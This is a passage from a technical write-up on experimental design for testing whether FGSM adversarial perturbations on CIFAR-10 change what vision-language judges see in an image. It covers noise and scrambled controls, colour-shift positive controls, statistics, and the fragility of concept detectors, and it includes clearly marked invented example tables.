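Write s for a judge's score, x for the clean image, δ for the FGSM perturbation and η for the control perturbation. The attack-specific effect is then

[s(x + δ) − s(x)] − [s(x + η) − s(x)] = s(x + δ) − s(x + η)

The clean score cancels out. It is still worth recording, because it reveals how much of the total change the control also causes. In this invented example, the scores are averages over airplane images that the classifier labels "bird" after the attack:

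| Similarity to | Clean | Random noise | FGSM | Change under noise | Change under FGSM | Attack-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "airplane" | 0.300 | 0.255 | 0.240 | −0.045 | −0.060 | −0.015 |
| "bird" | 0.200 | 0.185 | 0.195 | −0.015 | −0.005 | +0.010 |
| "frog" | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.095 | −0.005 | −0.005 | 0.000 |

FGSM lowers the "airplane" score by 0.060 compared with clean images, but noise alone produces three quarters of that fall. The "bird" score also falls under FGSM, but less than under noise, so the attack's pattern pushes the judge slightly towards "bird". The judge would still call the average image an airplane. Comparing FGSM only with clean images would overstate the pattern's effect on "airplane" and miss the shift towards "bird".

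Effects this small are hard to detect without many images. If the attack-specific change in "airplane" varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.05, an average over 50 images has a standard error of about 0.007, so a change of −0.015 is only about two standard errors from zero. With 400 images, the same change is six standard errors from zero. Averaging over several random draws of noise for each image would also help.

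### What each negative control rules out

| Control | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Matched random noise | The size of the change at each value | The whole pattern |
| FGSM perturbation from another image | The whole pattern | The match between pattern and photograph |
| Scrambled perturbation with the same spectrum | The size and the mix of fine and coarse detail | The positions of the light and dark patches |

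If FGSM changes the judge's scores more than matched random noise does, perturbation size cannot fully explain the difference. Clipping can distort this comparison. Where the sky is already at full brightness, FGSM may add brightness to every value, which clipping removes, while random noise still darkens about half of the values. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem by compressing their photographs to the range from 40 to 215 before adding perturbations of up to 40. For an epsilon of 16/255, a range from 16 to 239 is enough and reduces contrast by about an eighth. The experimenter should compress the clean images the same way and compute the attack on the compressed versions.

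Adding a perturbation to a different photograph tests whether its effect depends on the original image. If the perturbation that turned one airplane into a "bird" also raises the "bird" score of another airplane, or of a truck, the pattern has some bird-like effect of its own, at least for that judge. If the effect disappears, it may still have been semantic. Menn and colleagues found that untargeted perturbations, averaged over many networks, often resemble a faint negative of the object, and a negative of one airplane would not line up with another. Elsayed and colleagues' flipped perturbation has the same limitation.

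To make the scrambled perturbation, the experimenter computes the Fourier transform of the FGSM perturbation, keeps the strength of every wave and shifts each wave by a random amount, using the same shifts for red, green and blue. This preserves the spectrum, but the values are no longer all plus or minus epsilon. Replacing each value with epsilon times its sign corrects the size but slightly changes the spectrum, so the experimenter alternates between restoring the wave strengths and resetting the values until both are close to the original. Shuffling the pixels instead would flatten the spectrum. If the judge responds equally to the scrambled and original perturbations, it is probably reacting to texture.

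If the controls work, the attacked classifier should keep its original label for most of the control images, as the test networks did in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment. If a control changes the label nearly as often as FGSM does, either it has kept too much of the attack or epsilon is so large that damage to the image alone can change the label.

### Images with a deliberate change

A judge that finds no difference between FGSM and noise may not be sensitive enough to detect one. ConceptLens, for example, could not filter out training examples designed to link "cola" with Pepsi, because the shift was too weak. The test therefore needs positive controls, which are images whose content or colour the experimenter has changed.

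Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, provide a control for colour. They shift the hue of every pixel by one random amount and the saturation by another, but leave the value, which is the largest of the pixel's red, green and blue numbers, unchanged. For example, moving the hue halfway round the colour wheel turns a sky-blue pixel of (100, 150, 200) into an orange one of (200, 150, 100). Two of the three numbers change by 100, far more than FGSM allows, but a person still sees an airplane in the recoloured image.

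The word "semantic" in their title means that the object stays the same, which is almost the opposite of a semantic effect in the sense of a changed concept. A good judge should therefore register an orange sky while still matching the picture with "airplane". Ordinary classifiers do badly on these images:

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on colour-shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG16 | 93.6% | 5.7% |
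| Network trained on PGD images | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16 trained on colour-shifted images | 89.9% | 69.1% |

The low accuracies come from a search in which Hosseini and Poovendran tried up to 1,000 shifts per image and stopped when one fooled the network. The first shift, which changed only the hue, fooled the ordinary network on just over 14% of images. An experimenter testing a judge should use one random shift per image, because selecting the shifts that fool a classifier would favour unusual images.

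In *Concept-based Adversarial Attacks*, Schneider and Apruzzese (2022) change the object in a picture by mixing it with a picture from another class. One network compresses each picture into a code, and a second turns a blend of the two codes back into a picture, which must stay within a set distance of the original. In one version, the attacked network still gave the original class for 21% of handwritten digits and 53% of clothing pictures. Two networks not used in the attack scored almost the same, at 20% and 51–53%. A visible change of content should mislead different networks about equally. Nakkiran's attack, by contrast, fooled almost no network except its target.

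Schneider and Apruzzese did not test their method on CIFAR-10, whose photographs vary much more than digits do. The method also blurs unusual pictures, and some of its results resemble neither class. A CIFAR-10 version would need people to label the results. It would also need a control in which each airplane goes through the two networks without blending, because the blur alone might affect the judge's output.

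*Investigating Distributional Robustness* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020) offers finer control over what changes by altering the activations inside an image generator. The generator's early layers mainly affect shapes and settings, and its later layers affect texture and colour. People then removed the images whose correct label had changed. When only the last six layers were altered, it took an average change of 7.4 to make an ordinary ResNet50 give a randomly chosen wrong label, compared with 141 for an adversarially trained one. When only the first six were altered, the order reversed, with 89 for the ordinary model and 33 for the adversarially trained one. Running a judge on both sets of images would show whether it responds more to shape or to texture, which would help interpret its likely meaning when it shifts under FGSM. The experiments used ImageNet classes, so this method would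 also need adapting for CIFAR-10.

Positive controls also give the scores a scale. Suppose real bird photographs average 0.320 for "bird" and clean airplanes average 0.200. The attack-specific rise of 0.010 in the invented example is about a twelfth of the gap between airplanes and birds. That rise could be statistically significant but still too small to count as a change of object.

### Images, class pairs and judges

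Including failed attacks tests whether the concept shift is related to the error. If the "airplane" score falls more than it does under noise, but by the same amount in successful and failed attacks, the shift does not explain why the classifier changed its answer. If it falls further in the successful ones, the experimenter should compare images on which the classifier was equally confident before the attack, because attacks succeed more easily on ambiguous photographs.

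CIFAR-10 has 90 ordered pairs of different classes, and airplane-to-bird is one of the most likely to show a shift in "sky". Untargeted FGSM will produce very few examples of some pairs, such as ship-to-frog. Targeted FGSM can produce more, because the experimenter can aim each of the 1,000 test images in a class at each of the other nine classes. Targeting also means that the classifier's errors don't determine which airplane images are in the airplane-to-bird group. Some of these attacks will fail, but that is no reason to exclude them from the analysis.

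Ninety pairs, four epsilons and three judges give 1,080 comparisons per concept. At the usual 5% threshold, about 54 would look significant even if FGSM had no special effect. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) handles a similar problem by testing both of its models on the same images and applying the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With m comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. In one of the paper's experiments, a model built on named concepts changed its label more often than an ordinary one at every strength tested, but only one of the differences was still significant after the correction.

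Several judges are necessary because ALBEF and BLIP gave very different detection rates for the same C&W images. Agreement between judges is stronger evidence if they were trained on different data, but they could still all share a weakness with the attacked classifier. A smaller test with people, using the same images and controls, would help detect such a weakness.

### What each meaning of "semantic effect" predicts

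| Meaning | Measurement | Result if FGSM has this effect |
|---|---|---|
| People see different content | People name the object | They choose the new class more often with FGSM than with any negative control |
| The perturbation carries class information | A new network trains on perturbed images labelled with random target classes | It classifies clean images better than a network trained on scrambled perturbations |
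| Concepts change inside the attacked network | A reading for "wings" in a middle layer | The reading changes more than under the controls, and restoring it helps to restore the label |
| A second model links the image to other concepts | Scores from several judges | "Airplane" falls and "bird" rises relative to random and scrambled noise |

If FGSM acts on the judges only as noise, the original and scrambled perturbations should change the judges' scores by about the same amount in every class pair. The classifier's label would still change much more often under the original perturbations than under the scrambled ones.

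One row can give a positive result when another does not. An experimenter could find class information but no measurable shift in ALBEF, since a pattern that a new network can learn from may be too weak to affect a trained one. An experimenter could also find a shift in ALBEF but no class information, if the perturbation happens to exploit a weakness in ALBEF.

### Small pictures and missing labels

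Enlarging CIFAR-10 images for a judge can create a false difference between FGSM and random noise. A new pixel halfway between two neighbouring values changes by 8 if both values change by +8, but stays the same if they change by +8 and −8. Smooth enlargement therefore weakens fine grain more than broad patches, so an FGSM perturbation with larger patches than random noise will be stronger in the image the judge sees. The scrambled control avoids this because it has the same mix of fine and coarse detail as the FGSM perturbation. Repeating the test with another enlargement method would also help, as would leaving out any judge that cannot recognise the enlarged clean images.

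A dataset with larger images, such as STL-10, would reduce the problem. Its images are 96 by 96 pixels, and it shares nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes, with monkeys in place of frogs (*An evaluation of pre-trained models for feature extraction in image classification*, 2023).

The judge, like the classifier, can choose only among ten broad classes. Adding sentences for a kite, a helicopter, a cloud and a blurred photograph would show whether the judge matches the image to "bird" or only scores "airplane" lower. When Zhang and colleagues added classes to a ten-class task, the classifiers' labels were generally less stable if the new classes resembled the old ones.

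CIFAR-10 has no labels for parts such as wings, so nobody can check whether a judge's "wings" score is right. RIVAL10, a dataset from *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022), has such labels for about 26,000 larger ImageNet photographs in ten classes that match CIFAR-10's. Paid workers marked 18 attributes, including wings, wheels, beak and tail, and outlined where each one appears. A linear classifier that uses only these attributes identifies the class with 93.3% accuracy. The attributes don't include "body" or "sky", the two words that shifted most in Chang and colleagues' airplane example, although the outline of the whole object does separate it from the background.

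An experimenter could shrink RIVAL10 photographs to 32 by 32 pixels, attack them, and then attack the full-size originals. If the concept shift appears only in the small images, enlarging them is the likely cause.

The attribute labels also allow comparisons that depend less on a judge's overall scale. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) uses CLIP to test whether relevant attributes score higher than irrelevant ones. For a truck, "wheels" should score higher than "wings", and "metallic" higher than "tail". Six relevant and twelve irrelevant attributes give 72 such comparisons for trucks, out of a total of 522 across all ten classes. Noise that lowers every score by the same amount leaves the order unchanged, so a perturbation that makes "wings" score higher than "wheels" on a truck must have affected the two attributes differently.

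With the outlines, an experimenter can also perturb only the object or only the background. Moayeri and colleagues did this with random noise and defined relative foreground sensitivity as

(a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

where a_bg is accuracy with noise in the background, a_fg is accuracy with noise on the object, and ā is their average. If noise on the object lowers accuracy to 60% and noise in the background lowers it to 80%, the result is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. A value of 1 would mean that the model depends on the object as much as its average accuracy allows, and a negative value that it depends more on the background.

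They found low values for birds and ships, where noise in the background often had more effect than noise on the object. CLIP and other models trained by matching pairs also had lower values than models trained with labels. Their weakest noise had a standard deviation of 30/255, well above the usual FGSM strengths, so the size of the effect may not carry over. If it does, random noise in the sky could change CLIP's output for a bird or an airplane, and a shift in "sky" would need a noise control more than shifts in most other concepts.

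### Concept detectors are fragile too

A concept score can change without any change in the predicted class. Peng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning*, studied models that recognise classes absent from their training images. Such a model predicts attributes, such as "stripes", and then picks the class whose list of attributes fits best. Peng and colleagues used up to ten gradient-sign steps to push the attribute predictions as far as possible from their clean values, once with the predicted class held fixed and once without that limit. These are the errors in one model's attribute predictions for unfamiliar classes, multiplied by 100:

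| Images | Clean | Attacked, same class | Attacked, any class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 1.60 | 2.21 | 4.41 |
| Birds | 0.36 | 0.54 | 1.07 |
| Scenes | 1.09 | 1.45 | 3.74 |

The error rose by 33% to 50% when the class was held fixed and roughly tripled without that limit. Peng and colleagues conclude from example images that minor noise can change concept predictions drastically whether or not the class changes. Their averages support a weaker claim for the fixed-class attack, which they describe as introducing "mild semantic noise".

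The noise in this study was also far from random, because every step targeted the attributes. A single step barely changed the errors. One likely reason is that the attack maximises the squared difference from the clean predictions. At the clean image, this difference and its gradient are both zero, so a single step from there has no effect. We can therefore infer little about FGSM noise from this result. But it does show that a perturbation can change attribute scores without changing the class, so a shift in "wings" on a misclassified airplane need not have caused the error.

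Zhang and colleagues studied the same question with concept bottleneck models, which predict a set of named concepts and compute the class from those predictions. They used an image generator with editable concepts to switch several concepts at once, then compared a bottleneck model with an ordinary ResNet-50 on the resulting images. The number of concepts that changed was a poor predictor of whether the bottleneck model changed its label. The distance its internal concept scores moved was a better predictor, apparently because the model ignores many concepts that do not matter for the task. Counting the concepts that FGSM alters could therefore give a large number that has little bearing on the classification.

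The list of concepts also affects the result. On RIVAL10 with 27 concepts, the bottleneck model changed its label slightly less often than the ordinary one under the largest edits (9.29% against 9.42%). With 36 concepts, it did so more often (3.11% against 2.65%). The bottleneck model was harder to fool when an attacker altered the generator's input, but easier to fool when the attacker altered the concepts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck moves a model's sensitivity elsewhere rather than removing it. They did not perturb pixels, so none of these figures apply directly to FGSM.

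The choice of non-concept pictures, which Schnoor and colleagues warn can strongly affect a concept direction, can even reverse a reading. One simple method they analyse subtracts the average activations of the non-concept pictures from those of the concept pictures. Suppose a layer has two activations and the "wings" pictures average (3, 2). This invented example compares two sets of non-concept pictures:

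| Non-concept pictures | Their average | "Wings" direction | Change in the reading when an attack adds (−1, +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | (1, 2) | (2, 0) | −2 |
| Photographs of vehicles | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | +2 |

The same attack on the same network seems to remove wings in one case and add them in the other. According to Schnoor and colleagues' formula, collecting more pictures of the same kind reduces the direction's variance. It does not correct for the choice of kind, which shifts the average direction. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, they also manipulated a concept direction and changed how strongly the classes seemed to depend on the concept. A CIFAR-10 experiment should therefore repeat every internal reading with several different sets of non-concept pictures, and only changes that keep the same sign should be trusted.

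Some detectors do not depend on the part they are meant to detect. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes a study in which bottleneck models still output a value for a concept after researchers covered the part of the image that contained it. Other work in the survey found that such models also used the background to predict concepts. A "wings" detector might therefore respond to sky, which would make any shift under FGSM hard to interpret. Before the attack, researchers can use RIVAL10's outlines to cover the wings of a clean airplane with a grey patch and check whether the "wings" score falls. Covering an equal area of sky shows how much of the fall comes from the patch itself.
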